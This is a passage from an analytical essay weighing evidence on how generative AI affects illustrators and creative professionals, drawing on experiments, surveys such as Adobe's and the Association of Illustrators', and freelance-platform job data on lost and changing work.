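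Huang and colleagues explain this with a model of how a team picks its proposals. Suppose the team has n ideas of its own, the AI can add a more, and the team keeps the best k. Call the average quality of the best k out of N ideas M(N), and the quality of an ordinary idea μ. If AI comes late, the team keeps r extra ideas without comparing them with the others. Leaving aside development time, the advantage of early AI is

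M(n + a) − M(n) + [r / (k + r)] · [M(n) − μ].

Part of the gap is the gain from choosing among more ideas, and the rest is the loss from adding ideas that never had to compete. If a team keeps one idea, the best of 4 is typically 1.03 standard deviations above average and the best of 20 is 1.87 above, a gain of 0.84. Adding one unchecked, ordinary idea to the best of 4 lowers the average of the two by 0.51, which widens the gap further. The gap would be smaller if the ideas were similar or the team's judgement were imperfect. Late ideas also take time away from the ones the team has already chosen.

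The logs fit this account. When the search ended, teams with early AI had about 20 distinct ideas in their notes, and teams without it had about 4. Late-access teams then used the AI to start searching again. In the selection stage, 29% of their requests were for new ideas, compared with 11% for teams that had AI throughout. Late-access teams submitted 73% more proposals than teams without AI, with no clear gain in quality.

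The early-access teams' finished proposals were better, but they came from different ideas. The same logs show that 18.6 of the 20 or so ideas in these teams' notes came from the AI, while the number they wrote themselves fell from 3.9 to 1.3. Of the text these teams submitted, 71% matched material from the search stage, including the AI's answers, compared with 22% for teams without AI.

The experiment has weaknesses. The raters agreed only modestly, and the AI's instructions changed along with the timing, from generating ideas in the first stage to refining them in the second. The proposals were short texts, which a team can replace with much less effort than an illustrator needs to replace a picture.

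AI's usefulness in the later stages of design may depend on the user's skill. According to Huang and colleagues' summary, *The Double-Edged Roles of Generative AI in the Creative Process*, by Hou, Wang and colleagues, found that AI improved design work at the ideation stage, but at the implementation stage it helped novices and slowed experts. In the Figma trial, AI also helped novices, with managers gaining the most, but designers got faster on the hardest task. Both results could hold if AI helps experts only when the work is long and the result is already clear. Researchers at NYU Stern found that using AI to edit human-made ads did not significantly increase clicks, whereas ads that AI made from scratch did better.

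### Does early use only save time?

On this evidence, AI changes how the work is made when people take their first ideas from it. In Huang's teams, AI ideas displaced most of the teams' own before anyone chose between them, and in Chen and Chan's experiment the first draft still shaped the final copy. Wadinambiarachchi's students copied from the pictures in front of them, although Google Images had almost as much effect on them as Midjourney. Huang's teams did better work when they used AI early, but Chen and Chan's experts did worse with an AI draft.

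The process claim fits the Figma trial best, because the tool saved time and the design came out the same. But the researchers had fixed the design in advance, and the tool saved time in carrying it out. An illustrator who sketches first and then uses AI to work up the sketch is in a similar position. The image-search result suggests that even collecting references with AI, as Giulio Villa does, may affect an artist's ideas.

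How much this matters in professional work is still uncertain. An experiment to settle it would give working illustrators real briefs, randomly choose who may use an AI image generator before the first sketch, and follow each job through the client's changes to the final art. Judges would compare the finished pieces without knowing which were made with access to a generator, and the researchers would trace each piece back to the idea it came from.

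## Where working artists say they use the tools

Until someone runs such an experiment, the main evidence on everyday practice is what artists say they do. Two surveys published in 2026 had very different results. In Adobe's survey, most creative professionals said they welcome AI for brainstorming, and many photographers said they use it heavily for retouching. In a Carnegie Mellon University survey, 85% of artists said they never use it in their work.

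### Both ends of the job

Adobe's *How AI Is redistributing creative work* (2026) draws on a survey of 1,433 people in the US and UK in late April 2026. Of these, 606 were creative professionals, who earn their living mainly from design, photography, video, illustration or similar work. The others were "creators", a group that includes hobbyists. Adobe sells many of these AI tools, but respondents did not know which company was behind the survey.

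| Task | Group | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming | All US professionals | 84.8% positive about AI's effect |
| Removing distracting background elements | US photo professionals | 57.6% use AI substantially |
| Combining several images | US photo professionals | 50.0% use AI substantially |
| Visual effects | US video creators | 48.6% use AI substantially |
| Colour and tone retouching | US photo professionals | 45.1% use AI substantially |
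| Reviews with collaborators | All US professionals | 24.1% use AI |
| Filming | US video professionals | 13.3% use AI |
| Setting up camera and lighting | US photo professionals | 8.1% use AI |

More than a few photographers use the tools for retouching, which is execution work done at the end of a job, so the tools are useful for more than ideas. They haven't spread to every part of the work, though, since relatively few people use them for filming and reviews.

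The tasks people hand over at the start and end of the process are ones where a bad result does little harm. They can ignore a poor idea. A photographer who wants a passer-by removed from a picture knows what it should look like, can see at once whether the edit worked, and can undo it. Capture is different because someone has to be in the room with the product and the lights, and review is different because its purpose is for people to agree. In the middle of the process, the artist has to commit to a direction and keep every later version consistent with it, so mistakes do more harm.

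The finishing figures come from photography and video, where a camera has usually made the picture already, so we can learn little from them about illustration. The groups are also small. If the 403 US professionals were divided equally among four fields, each would have about 100 people and a margin of error of about 10 points.

The table also mixes how people feel about the tools with how they use them. Adobe surveyed nearly 2,000 people in the US, UK and Japan for *How Creatives are thinking about AI* (2026) and asked the same questions about six tasks, which makes comparison easier.

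| Task | AI helps at least a little | AI does a substantial amount or all | AI lets untrained people do it "a lot" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researching references and styles | 85.8% | 45.2% | 48.7% |
| Brainstorming | 83.3% | 38.2% | 51.2% |
| Preparing final work (sizes, formats) | 73.5% | 38.6% | 39.9% |
| Revising after feedback | 66.8% | 32.3% | 39.8% |
| Organising files | 65.0% | 36.9% | 38.0% |
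| Reviewing with collaborators or clients | 56.4% | 27.1% | 31.0% |

Many more artists use AI for brainstorming than for preparing final files, but about the same number use it heavily for each. AI therefore looks like an early-stage tool partly because so many people use it lightly for ideas. The heavy use in preparing files is not evidence that AI does the skilled part of finishing, because preparing sizes and formats is more mechanical than drawing.

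Use of AI in reviews is low but may rise. A third of respondents said they were open to using it there but had not started, and only about one in ten was closed to it. The last column is relevant to the claim about value because it shows that brainstorming is the task respondents most often think AI has opened to people without training, a group that includes clients.

Illustrators are more cautious about AI than other groups. Among US illustrators and artists, 25% were sceptical of AI or against it, compared with 13% of graphic designers. Adobe also identifies a group of "Deliberate Skeptics", about 10% of the sample, nearly half of whom have at least ten years' experience. They resist AI most in brainstorming, which they find creative and enjoyable. Palumbo takes a similar position, refusing to let AI make preliminary sketches.

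### Who answers the survey

Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026), in *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, surveyed 378 professional visual artists between October 2025 and January 2026. Of these, 85% never used generative AI in their work, 99% disliked it, and 92% disliked it strongly. Some had tried image generators but stopped because the results were unusable or because they learned that developers had trained the software on artists' work without permission. Those who did use AI often limited it to peripheral tasks, such as transcribing meetings or finding marketing keywords. A few used Photoshop's generative features to extend or fill in a picture.

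AI still affected these artists' work when they refused to use it. Every day, 45% of respondents came across AI-generated images in their practice. One 3D artist described having to "springboard off" generated pictures that clients sent. Another, afraid of false accusations, now records the making of most pieces to prove that no AI was involved. AI can therefore change how artists work even if they have never used an image generator.

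The 85% is not a reliable estimate for the whole profession. Jiang, who is also a professional illustrator, found 35 participants through flyers at an artists' convention and through trusted colleagues. The other 343 came from posts that artists in Jiang's network shared on Bluesky, Tumblr, Instagram and similar sites. This second group had to supply evidence that they were artists, such as a portfolio, but they may not have been typical of the profession. The survey was unpaid, and its stated subject was AI's impact on the workplace. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that this may have attracted people with strong negative views.

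If half of all professional artists never used AI, but non-users were nearly six times as likely as users to fill in a survey like this one, non-users would make up 85% of respondents.

The same kind of selection could also make AI use look more common than it is. Adobe's *AI helps creative pros meet growing demand* (2026) reports that only 1% of creatives use no AI at all. If half of artists were non-users, users would have to be 99 times as likely to take part in the survey, which is hard to believe. The surveys must also have reached different kinds of people. Adobe surveyed creatives who produce marketing content in volume, while Jiang and colleagues heard from many illustrators, as well as comics artists and tattoo artists, some of whom choose clients who want work made without AI.

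The surveys may also count use differently. Adobe's figures count a photographer who removes a passer-by with an AI feature in Photoshop as a user. Someone who thinks generative AI means typing a request into Midjourney might use the same feature and still answer "never" when asked about their use.

### Samples with less at stake

Figures from the polling company Gallup are the least likely to reflect opinions about AI art, because its panel covers workers across the whole US economy. Makridis reports in *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing* that about one in four artists uses AI frequently, compared with one in five workers overall. Artists are more likely than other workers to use it to generate ideas. They also use it for small tasks, pulling information together and supporting collaboration.

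Makridis concludes that AI mainly helps in the early stages of creative work. But the conclusion comes from comparing artists with other workers, which does not show that artists use AI more for ideas than for finishing. The artists in Gallup's data also include dancers, actors and musicians. In US data to 2024, Makridis found little sign that pay had fallen in the artistic occupations most exposed to AI, but the measure of exposure is based on language models, which are a poor guide to what image generators can do.

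Before building their benchmark, Hopkins and colleagues asked 50 freelancers on Contra in November 2025 how much of their creative process AI supported. Twenty-seven said 1–25%, 16 said 25–50%, four said 50–75%, two said 75–100%, and one used no AI. The average is about 27%, taking the middle of each range. That suggests AI does more than help with a little brainstorming, but people still do most of the work. Two-thirds said they earned more with AI, though the survey may have missed freelancers who had lost their clients to AI and were no longer active on the network.

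Contra Labs' *Creative Intelligence Report* (2026) advertises a survey of more than 150,000 working creatives, but even a sample that large would be misleading if it did not include people who had left the trade.

Many creative professionals use AI tools without approving of them. ZURB's *Your best people aren't quitting, they're looking sideways* cites a survey of 882 professionals by the trade magazine Creative Boom, in which 86% used AI tools but only 10% thought the effect on their industry was positive. *Four in five designers 81 percent say AI dulls creativity* (2026), from the university research group DIGIT Lab, reports similar unease among British designers.

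Envato, which sells stock images and AI tools, surveyed 1,033 creatives in 103 countries and territories. *Creatives use AI daily, but few are earning more from it* (May, 2026), an article Envato sponsored, reports that daily use rose from 49% to 58% in a year and active avoidance rose from 3% to 8%. More than half of the AI users had used it on important client work without telling the client, so clients are probably a poor source on how much AI goes into the work they buy.

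### Game studios and an advertising firm

*Exploring the opportunities and risks of generative AI for game development* (Daneels) is based on interviews with 20 Belgian game developers. Most were sceptical of generative AI and found it more useful for code than for art. For creative work, they used it early on to suggest place names, fill moodboards and supply temporary voices for prototypes. One developer was happy with AI voices "as long as it's not in the final result".

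Their most common complaint was quality. One said that making images by hand was faster. Another, a developer, showed a client mock-ups containing generated pictures. The client liked the pictures and would have accepted them as finished art, but the developer refused to use them because that would have taken work from illustrators and designers. An outsider who saw only the released product might have thought the AI images were missing because of the software's limits.

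The sample was small, and only two of the 20 gave artist or art director as their job. Daneels notes that research in Finland and Poland also found that developers favoured the tools in the early stages. Interviewees in *Generative AI in the creative sector*, published by Massey University in New Zealand, also used the tools for storyboards, prototypes and tedious jobs such as transcribing interviews.

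A Japanese company has used AI in the middle of the job. Ogawa, Okafuji and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Collaboration between Professional Designers and Decision-making AI*, interviewed 12 designers of online ads in autumn 2024. The company had required its designers to use a system with the pseudonym AdScoreAI since 2020. The system predicts how well an ad will perform and scores it, but does not generate pictures. Designers must normally beat the score of the client's best current ad. They finish about nine ads a day, spending around 50 minutes on each.

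Designers used to imagine the finished ad and work backwards from it. With AdScoreAI, they try several versions at each step and keep the one that scores best, often without a final picture in mind. One said the thinking process was "completely reversed". Some liked spending less time torn between options, and some found it convenient to justify a design to the sales team with its score. Ten of the 12 designers complained about fiddling with designs just to get a winning score. One lost all trust in the system when it gave a high score to a picture of the Earth exploding, in a project aimed at women.

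Most of the researchers work for the parent company that built AdScoreAI, and a manager at the design company chose the interviewees, so the criticism is probably not exaggerated. Adobe argues that as AI speeds up the beginning and end of a job, people's work moves toward selection and direction. At the design company, software was already doing much of the selecting before image generators were in common use. When an employer can measure the result, as online advertisers can by counting clicks, choosing is no safer from automation than drawing.

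### More to choose from, less time to choose

Adobe says that selecting, directing, dealing with clients and accounting for how the work was made now take up more of the job. It bases this on interviews and the pattern of use, and admits that it has no records of how people divide their time. *Decision paralysis, lost conviction and no juniors* (Cowan, 2026) reports that in-house creative leaders at large brands described the same change in interviews with the production company MikeTeevee.

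Mike Pearson of the furniture retailer Wayfair says nobody used to ask an art director for thirty 30-second ads that were only slightly different. Watching them all once takes 15 minutes. James Hurst, who leads creative work at the meal-kit company HelloFresh, says some teams suffer from "real decision paralysis" because they can make almost endless variations for almost nothing. Hurst also describes meetings in which someone without training loves a picture they generated but the expert thinks it is bad. The expert then has to explain a judgement that nobody used to challenge.

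Some of the new work exists only because clients and rivals have the same software. A creative director told Adobe that the team comes up with ideas for a client, then gives the brief to an AI and starts again if it suggests any of the same ideas. This lengthens the ideation stage, contrary to the claim that AI speeds up the early stages.

There is less agreement about deadlines. A film director told Adobe that pitches for commercials have to be ready in two or three days, including time to study the company and its earlier campaigns. In Adobe's *Creatives say AI is helping them meet growing demand for content* (2026), nearly three in four respondents worried that bosses and clients would push demand to impossible levels. Yet 65% of the artists in Jiang's survey had seen no change in how quickly people expected their work, while 33% had seen deadlines shorten. Because these artists were inclined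 to report harm, the 65% suggests that the pressure is far from universal. It may be stronger in advertising than in publishing, where one illustrator said clients strongly discourage AI.

At MikeTeevee's brands, the time saved does not seem to have given people more free time. Thomas Ranese, chief marketing officer of the software company Intuit, says that everyone talks about efficiency but is "working twice as hard as they've ever worked".

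D&AD (2026), a non-profit that runs design and advertising awards, published a report in August based on conversations with 197 creative leaders. Shutterstock Studios, part of a company that sells images and AI tools, sponsored it. D&AD says that AI has made the work faster but 70% of agencies have not changed what they charge, and that clients have received the benefit. The claim about clients follows only if agencies charge by the hour. D&AD recommends charging for decisions and intellectual property instead of delivery.

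### Where juniors learned the craft

The report's most serious warning is about training. According to Creative Boom's *D&AD has a stark message for creatives*, D&AD lists layouts, first drafts, mock-ups, research and iteration as the tasks AI is taking over, and adds that "the repetition was the curriculum". For example, an assistant who has had thirty thumbnails rejected has learned why a heron's neck cannot cross the lettering, and can spot the same fault in someone else's work.

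People learn execution by doing many of the early tasks, which is a problem for the view that AI will take the early stages and leave execution to people. If juniors stop doing those tasks, some years later fewer people will be able to finish a piece, or check one that software has finished.

Ji Han, a design researcher at DIGIT Lab, says that language models sometimes reach the level of a novice designer but remain far behind experts. If that is right, employers save the most by replacing novices, who would otherwise have become the experts. In MikeTeevee's report, Jason McKean, a creative director at the phone company Verizon, asks where mid-level talent will come from once AI does the entry-level work.

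The IPA (2026), the trade body for British advertising agencies, counted 14.3% fewer staff at creative and other non-media agencies in September 2025 than a year earlier. Creative Boom reports that the share of employees aged 25 and under at the IPA's members fell from 17.4% to 11.8% in three years.

AI's part in these job losses is unclear. Only 8% of UK agencies blame it directly for job cuts, and D&AD also points to mergers and cost-cutting. In the US, workers aged 20 to 24 held 10.5% of advertising and public relations jobs in 2019 and 6.5% five years later, a period that began before image generators were on sale. MikeTeevee's report also concludes that junior roles were disappearing before AI sped up the process.

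The effect on skill would be slow at first and then uneven. Suppose a trade has 1,000 trained people who each work for 30 years, so about 33 retire and 33 join each year. If a third fewer join, the total falls by only about 11% in ten years, and clients might hardly notice. But the number of people with five to ten years' experience, who do much of the demanding production work, will have fallen by a third, and those who remain could charge more. The value claim might hold for today's skilled illustrators and designers but not for people who never got a first job.

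A freelance illustrator who draws every day will keep improving even if agencies use AI for their mock-ups, so drawing is less at risk than skills people learn mostly at work, such as retouching or preparing a campaign in forty formats. Some young professionals also choose to learn by hand. In Adobe's second survey, 18% of US professionals with one or two years' experience used AI daily, compared with 47% of those with six to nine years. One respondent aged 18 to 24 said AI often skips the mistakes "where most of my growth happens".

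Adobe estimates that 12 million American adults are training for creative work, of whom 56% have no formal creative education and 77% consider generative AI very important to their future careers. With AI, they can produce polished pictures from the start, but they may find it harder to tell what is wrong with those pictures.

In Creative Bloq's *Replacing creative jobs with AI could have a hidden cost*, D&AD proposes redesigning junior jobs around critique, taste and cultural awareness rather than preserving them as they were. Evidence from Schön's architecture school makes it doubtful that people can learn to judge work without making much of it. Petra learned there by drawing and by watching Quist draw over her plans. The Japanese ad designers used AdScoreAI as a substitute for critique, but it gave them a score without reasons. One said that with feedback from AI alone, "I don't feel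 like I'm growing".

A senior designer who explains what is wrong with a layout could do much better, if agencies pay for the time. Execution skill can probably last where someone pays for practice or people practise for its own sake. D&AD expects the lack of juniors to lead to a shortage of seniors by 2031. An earlier sign would be agencies bidding up the pay of designers with five to ten years' experience.

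## Lost commissions, new briefs and job data

Agency staff numbers are a poor guide to how illustrators are doing, because many illustrators live on commissions. If the value claim is right, people who are good at execution should still be getting those commissions, at rates at least as high as before. The Association of Illustrators, a British trade body, published its survey *AI and the Future of Illustration* in autumn 2026. Of the 549 illustrators who answered, 46% had lost work because a client used generative AI instead, up from 32% in 2025.

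The fullest account of the results is 新京报's *AI冲击插画行业，英国近半数受访者曾因此失去工作机会* (2026), from a newspaper known in English as the Beijing News. It gives these figures:

| Illustrators' experience | Share |
|---|---|
| A client's brief or reference board contained AI-generated images | 62% |
| A client used AI and the illustrator lost work | 46% |
| A client asked the illustrator to copy, alter or redraw an AI-generated image | 36% |
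| Clients pressed for a lower fee | 31% |
| Clients asked for faster delivery | 27% |

More than half also said their illustration income had fallen over the past 12 months. Of those, 22% had lost more than half of that income.

A client who sends a generated picture has taken over some of the ideation. If a brewery puts a generated heron on a moodboard, it may show only that the brewery likes muted colours, and the illustrator still has plenty to decide. If the brewery asks the illustrator to redraw that heron, the composition is settled and the brewery is paying for execution. At least 26% of respondents had received AI pictures but no request to redraw one, so using them only as a reference is common too.

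The redrawing jobs, like the requests for "something like this" that the art director Paul Scott Canavan described, support the capability claim but count against the process claim. Their effect on the value claim depends on what the client would have done without AI. If the brewery would have paid for the whole job, the illustrator has lost part of a commission. If it could never have afforded that, the redrawing is extra work. The published figures don't separate these cases, but they do show both lost work and new work. Corrêa de Brito (2026), in *Quase metade dos ilustradores britânicos, incluindo quadrinistas, já perdeu trabalho*, reports that comic artists lost jobs to AI and also took jobs redrawing or refining its output.

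People in other creative trades have described a similar shift. Queen Mary University of London's *Creative industry workers feel job worth and security under threat from AI* summarises workshops and surveys with 335 people in Britain during 2024. Participants said they often reviewed AI-generated work instead of making their own, and believed this lowered the price of their work.

### How far to trust the illustrators' survey

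The rise from 32% to 46% is too large to be due to chance alone, since the margin of error on 549 answers is about 4 points. But the question seems to be whether an illustrator has ever lost work to AI, so among the same people that share can rise but not fall, even in a year when losses slow down. If the same kind of people answered both times, about one in five of those who had lost no work by 2025 lost some in the following year.

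They may not have been the same kind of people. The association put out an open link and asked people to pass it on to illustrators, agents, educators and graduates. It said it would use the answers in campaigning and in talks with government. It also invited illustrators whom AI had not affected, but they had less reason to spend ten minutes answering.

The overall figure of 46% also depends on who responded. Among respondents who considered themselves part of a marginalised group, 60% had lost work to AI, compared with 36% of the others. These rates average to 46% if about 42% of respondents belonged to the first group. If 20% had, the overall figure would have been 41%.

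Illustrators also have to guess why a client didn't call. Creative Boom interviewed one who used to get steady enquiries about album covers, merchandise and beer labels, and then had a year that was "a ghost town". Some of those clients may have generated their own labels, and some may have run out of money. An illustrator could wrongly blame AI for a slump, or lose a job to it without ever finding out. The association itself warns against blaming AI for all of illustrators' troubles, because a weak economy and years of squeezed creative budgets have hurt them too.

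Among illustrators who knew they had lost work to AI and could estimate how much, just over three quarters put the past year's loss below £10,000, and just under half put it below £2,500.

### The photographers' figures

About 600 of the 3,000 members of Britain's Association of Photographers answered its survey in January 2026, and 58% of them said they had lost commissions to generative AI, according to Videomaker's *Survey shows that 58% of photographers have lost commissioned work*. The average reported loss was £34,900, up from £14,400 a year earlier.

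Several of the published figures are wrong or inconsistent. The Association of Photographers' press release *Brave New World?* (2026) says members' income is "down by 142%", which is impossible. The 142% is the rise in the average reported loss, and PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* reports that respondents' income rose by 10% over the year. The association also says its members licensed 65% fewer commissioned images, but Videomaker reports that the average fell from 10,500 images a person to 4,800, a drop of 54%.

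PetaPixel gives the total loss as "£1,012 million ($1.4M)". Judging by the dollar amount, the writer probably meant £1.012 million. Dividing that by the average loss of £34,900 gives 29, so probably only about 29 of the roughly 350 photographers who said they had lost work named a sum. With so few responses, a few lost advertising campaigns would change the average substantially. Earlier, in 1854 Photography's *It is time for image-makers to get organised to protect themselves*, the association's chief executive had multiplied the 2025 average by the total number of members to estimate a loss of £43.2 million. That assumes that members who didn't reply lost as much as those who did.

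The 58% figure has a similar weakness. The true share of members who lost work could be anywhere from 12%, if nobody who ignored the survey had lost any, to 92%, if all of them had. It is unlikely to be near either end, but a sample of volunteers can't narrow the range much further.

Earlier surveys also found losses. In 2024, a quarter of the illustrators in a Society of Authors survey had lost work to AI, according to WritersServices. Among photographers, the share was 30% in September 2024. Videomaker gives 58% for both 2025 and 2026, which suggests either that losses stopped spreading to new people or that different people replied. The rise in photographers' income, despite fewer pictures, could be because the cheap jobs disappeared first or because those who had lost most had already left the association.

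### Comparing kinds of work before and after

Economists estimate what illustrators would have earned without AI, which a survey can't show. They compare how work that a new tool can do and work that it can't changed after the tool came out. Suppose a freelance site carried 1,000 illustration jobs a month before image generators and 800 afterwards, a fall of 20%, while bookkeeping jobs, which image generators can't do, fell by 10%, from 2,000 to 1,800. If illustration would have fallen by 10% anyway, there would have been 900 jobs, so image generators reduced the number from 900 to 800, or by 11%.

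Researchers usually do this for many categories at once, with an equation such as

outcome = β₀ + β₁ · (exposed × after) + u + T + ε,

where *exposed* is 1 for illustration and 0 for bookkeeping, *after* is 1 once the tool exists, u is a category's usual level, T is whatever happened to the whole market that month, and ε is the unexplained remainder. With the outcome in logarithms, β₁ in the example is ln(0.8) − ln(0.9), or about −0.12.

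The method fails if the two kinds of work were already following different trends. It also understates the damage if AI harms the comparison work too. For example, if language models were taking jobs from bookkeepers, part of the illustrators' loss would look like a general slump.

Freelance sites suit the method because they record jobs as clients post them. An early study by Hui, Reshef and Zhou found significant falls in employment and earnings for freelancers in artistic trades after the release of DALL-E 2 and Midjourney, according to *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025). Demirci, Hannane and Zhu found that postings for image creation dropped by 17%. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that graphic design and 3D modelling both had double-digit falls, and that the remaining jobs in the exposed categories tended to be more complex and better paid.

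*AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026) points out that not every early study agreed. Liu and colleagues (2023), in *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI*, used data from Upwork, a large freelance site, and found almost no change in the number of image-related jobs after the first public text-to-image tool appeared. Their coefficient (β₁) was −0.002 for job postings and −0.150 for completed deals. The second figure would be a fall of about 14% if the outcomes are in logarithms, as such counts usually are. They concluded that the tools might not yet be powerful enough to affect many jobs.

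That was a reasonable reading at the time. All these studies began when the software still drew extra fingers and garbled lettering, so they are now mostly of historical interest. But they show that clients started to buy less from some artists years before the tools could edit a picture reliably. This is a problem for the value claim, because the limits of the early tools did not protect every artist who could do better.

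### Upwork in 2026

The newest platform data come from Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026), in *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, a joint study by OpenAI and Upwork. They sorted more than 36,000 ChatGPT conversations into Upwork's job categories and compared them with the work clients were paying freelancers to do. The percentage changes below are calculated from the shares they report.

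| Category | Share of Upwork job posts, first half of 2026 | Change in that share over a year | Share of ChatGPT conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video and animation | 9.98% | up 16% | 1.02% |
| 3D modelling and CAD | 1.34% | up 3% | 0.14% |
| Graphic, editorial and presentation design | 10.47% | down 1% | 2.30% |
| Art and illustration | 1.10% | down 11% | 5.91% |
| Web and mobile design | 5.16% | down 12% | 0.15% |

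Art and illustration is more than five times as prominent in ChatGPT as on Upwork, while for graphic design the ratio is reversed. This is probably because ChatGPT can make a passable picture, whereas a brochure or slide deck has to include the client's own words and numbers and be editable by colleagues. But the ChatGPT sample includes personal conversations, in which people may make pictures they would never have hired an illustrator for, such as a birthday picture of a dog.

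The growth in video fits the tests of AI output, in which video models were the worst at making targeted changes, but it may also just mean that businesses want more video. Web design lost share even though hardly anyone does it in ChatGPT, which doesn't fit a simple pattern of substitution. Clients may be using other software for it, such as tools that turn a conversation into a working page. Chin and colleagues found that 43 of 63 categories followed the expected pattern, in which work that is common in ChatGPT loses share on Upwork and uncommon work gains it.

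These are shares of Upwork's postings, so they don't show whether the number of jobs rose or fell. A category can keep its share and still lose jobs if total postings fall, as Upwork's did between early 2023 and early 2025. Chin and colleagues call their evidence descriptive and don't claim to have isolated AI's effect. Their employers also have an interest in the result, since OpenAI would not want to be blamed for ending freelance work and Upwork needs clients to keep hiring.

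Fixed-price jobs that involve AI have budgets about 52% higher than other jobs in the same category and month. Chin and colleagues count a job as involving AI if the client asks for AI skills, requires AI tools or wants someone to improve AI output. These jobs combine slightly more tasks than others, and the clients who post them may be bigger companies, so the gap doesn't show that an illustrator who learns the software will earn 52% more. Earlier Upwork research, which Chin and colleagues cite, found that small, separate jobs that involve carrying out a task with AI were becoming more common but less lucrative. Cleaning up a single generated image is probably one of these jobs.

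### A market where prices fell and orders rose

Demand for pictures can also grow when they get cheaper, and in at least one market it grew a lot. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (2023) studied China's leading site for outsourcing art. An advanced image model leaked without warning and cut the cost of anime-style pictures much more than that of other genres, so the leak worked like an experiment with the other genres as the comparison.

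The study reports that average prices fell by 64%, the number of orders rose by 121% and revenue rose by 56%. These can't all be percentage changes in a single market, because those changes in prices and orders would cut revenue by about 20%. The numbers fit if they are differences in logarithms, because −0.64 + 1.21 = 0.57. In that case, prices fell by about 47%, orders more than tripled and revenue rose by about 75%.

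Demand grew enough for total spending to rise even though prices fell. Artists already established on the site kept most of the market and gained most from the change. This is the best evidence for the value claim, since artists as a group earned more after an AI model became able to do much of their work. But they did so by filling many more orders at much lower prices, and presumably by using the tools themselves. An artist who kept drawing every picture by hand at the same speed would have had to accept about half the old fee or lose the order. The result also comes from the months after one leak, when few clients could yet run such a model on their own.

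### Illustrators and comic artists on Pixiv

*Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) compares illustrators and comic artists, two groups with similar skills, on Pixiv, a site for anime and manga pictures. It follows artists who were on the site before a well-known image generator launched and did not adopt it as their main tool. Illustrators posted significantly less after the launch. Comic artists were less affected, which the researchers attribute to the need to match style closely from one panel to the next.

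That difference supports at least the part of the capability claim about keeping a character the same. It suggests that execution skill protects people when the software lacks that skill. The protection could be temporary, since in 2026 the makers of image models have been promising consistent characters.

Kim and colleagues identify two reasons the illustrators cut back. Their pictures attracted fewer bookmarks after the launch, and artists who rely on an audience for income need that attention. The illustrators also faced direct competition, and those who drew characters from franchises that AI users had flooded, such as Pokémon, cut back more than those who drew less popular subjects. The more exposed illustrators then began avoiding tags common on AI pictures and spread their work over more franchises.

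The study looks at posting on Pixiv, which differs from client work, and does not measure commissions. But it shows that an illustrator can reach fewer people even when the drawings are as good as ever, a harm that measuring the time and quality of a particular job would miss.

### Pay, hours and jobs

National statistics cover far more people than any freelance site, though they describe illustrators less precisely. Makridis made a before-and-after comparison between the artistic occupations most exposed to AI and less exposed ones, and found little sign that pay had fallen in the most exposed group. The employment results were less stable, and some estimates showed slower growth in the exposed occupations. Hours changed more clearly than pay, and Makridis suggests that artists may be doing more rounds of revision and coordination without earning more for it. If annual income stays level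 while hours rise by 5%, hourly pay falls by nearly 5%.

Because Makridis measured exposure to language models, occupations that work mostly with pictures may have been in the comparison group. The method would then have trouble detecting any harm to them from image generators, so the result is weak evidence about illustrators.

The raw employment figures look worse. Wilkins (2026), in *Creative Industries Have Been Eviscerated by AI, Data Shows*, reports a count by the data journalist Joseph Politano, based on official statistics, that the US has lost more than 200,000 creative and media jobs in four years, almost 50,000 of them in the last year. Politano found that only the recessions of 2001 and 2008 had losses as fast and as long. The steepest falls were in film and sound recording, broadcasting, publishing and digital arts such as graphic design, while museums and the performing arts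 gained jobs.

Despite the headline, the count doesn't separate AI from other causes. It has no comparison group, and it includes broadcasters and publishers, whose business has been changing for reasons that predate image generators. The pattern partly fits an effect of AI, since work delivered as a digital file shrank while some work that must be done in person grew. But a shift in spending from television and magazines to live events would produce much the same pattern.

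Adobe, by contrast, reports that creative hiring is up. Its researchers counted about 10,500 US job postings for creative professionals in September 2025 and about 11,300 in April 2026, a rise of 8%. But the two counts came from different sources. The first came from Indeed, Behance and Dribbble, three websites where employers advertise. After a policy change at Indeed, the researchers took the second from Revelio Labs, a data company. If Revelio covers the market just 8% more fully than the three websites did, that alone would account for the increase. The counts were also taken at different times of year, and Adobe notes that postings are not hires.

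The breakdown is more useful than the total, though it has the same flaw. The share of postings that asked for AI skills rose from 10% to 15%, so the number that did not ask for them rose by less than 2%, from about 9,450 to 9,600. Medium and large companies placed 64% of the postings in the first wave and 69% in the second. This means they placed 16% more postings, while small businesses and people working alone placed 7% fewer.

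### Small jobs go first

The evidence of lost work is most consistent for small, cheap jobs. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* reports that Teutloff and colleagues found the sharpest falls in demand for AI-replaceable work on freelance sites in short-term jobs. Several people Adobe surveyed said they were making fewer social media posts because clients now generate their own, and one phrase for the result was "AI mid", meaning acceptable but unremarkable. In PetaPixel's *Photographers Raise Concerns as AI Use Surges Among Clients* (2026), an anonymous photographer worries most about losing "boring, forgettable 'functional' photography".

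*Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) reports interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh, 11 of whom worked in design and media. Ten of those 11 used generative AI, and seven said it was replacing work. A 25-year-old graphic designer said that a logo used to take three to five days and that AI could now make one in 15 minutes at most.

Logos, social media posts and plain product photographs are finished pieces, so a client who makes one with AI takes over the execution as well as the idea. The value claim is therefore wrong for this part of the trade. Three labels for a small brewery are the kind of job at risk.

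Demand for larger work has held up better. Adobe's respondents described steady demand for commercial advertisements and other work that customers will see and judge the company by. Yiu and colleagues, as summarised by Chin and colleagues, found that the freelancers most exposed to AI left their old fields and bid for higher-value contracts, although specialised skills made the move harder for some. This is the best-supported part of the value claim, but much of the support comes from interviews, and the earlier surveys show that many people have not benefited.

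The split among illustrators was visible before the latest survey. The Daily Cartoonist's *State of illustration 2025 anxiety rising income is not* (2025) reports that median earnings were rising for full-time illustrators in the US and UK but shrinking for some others, and that more illustrators were taking jobs outside the field. Most creatives in the Envato survey used AI every day, but May reports that only one in four had benefited financially.

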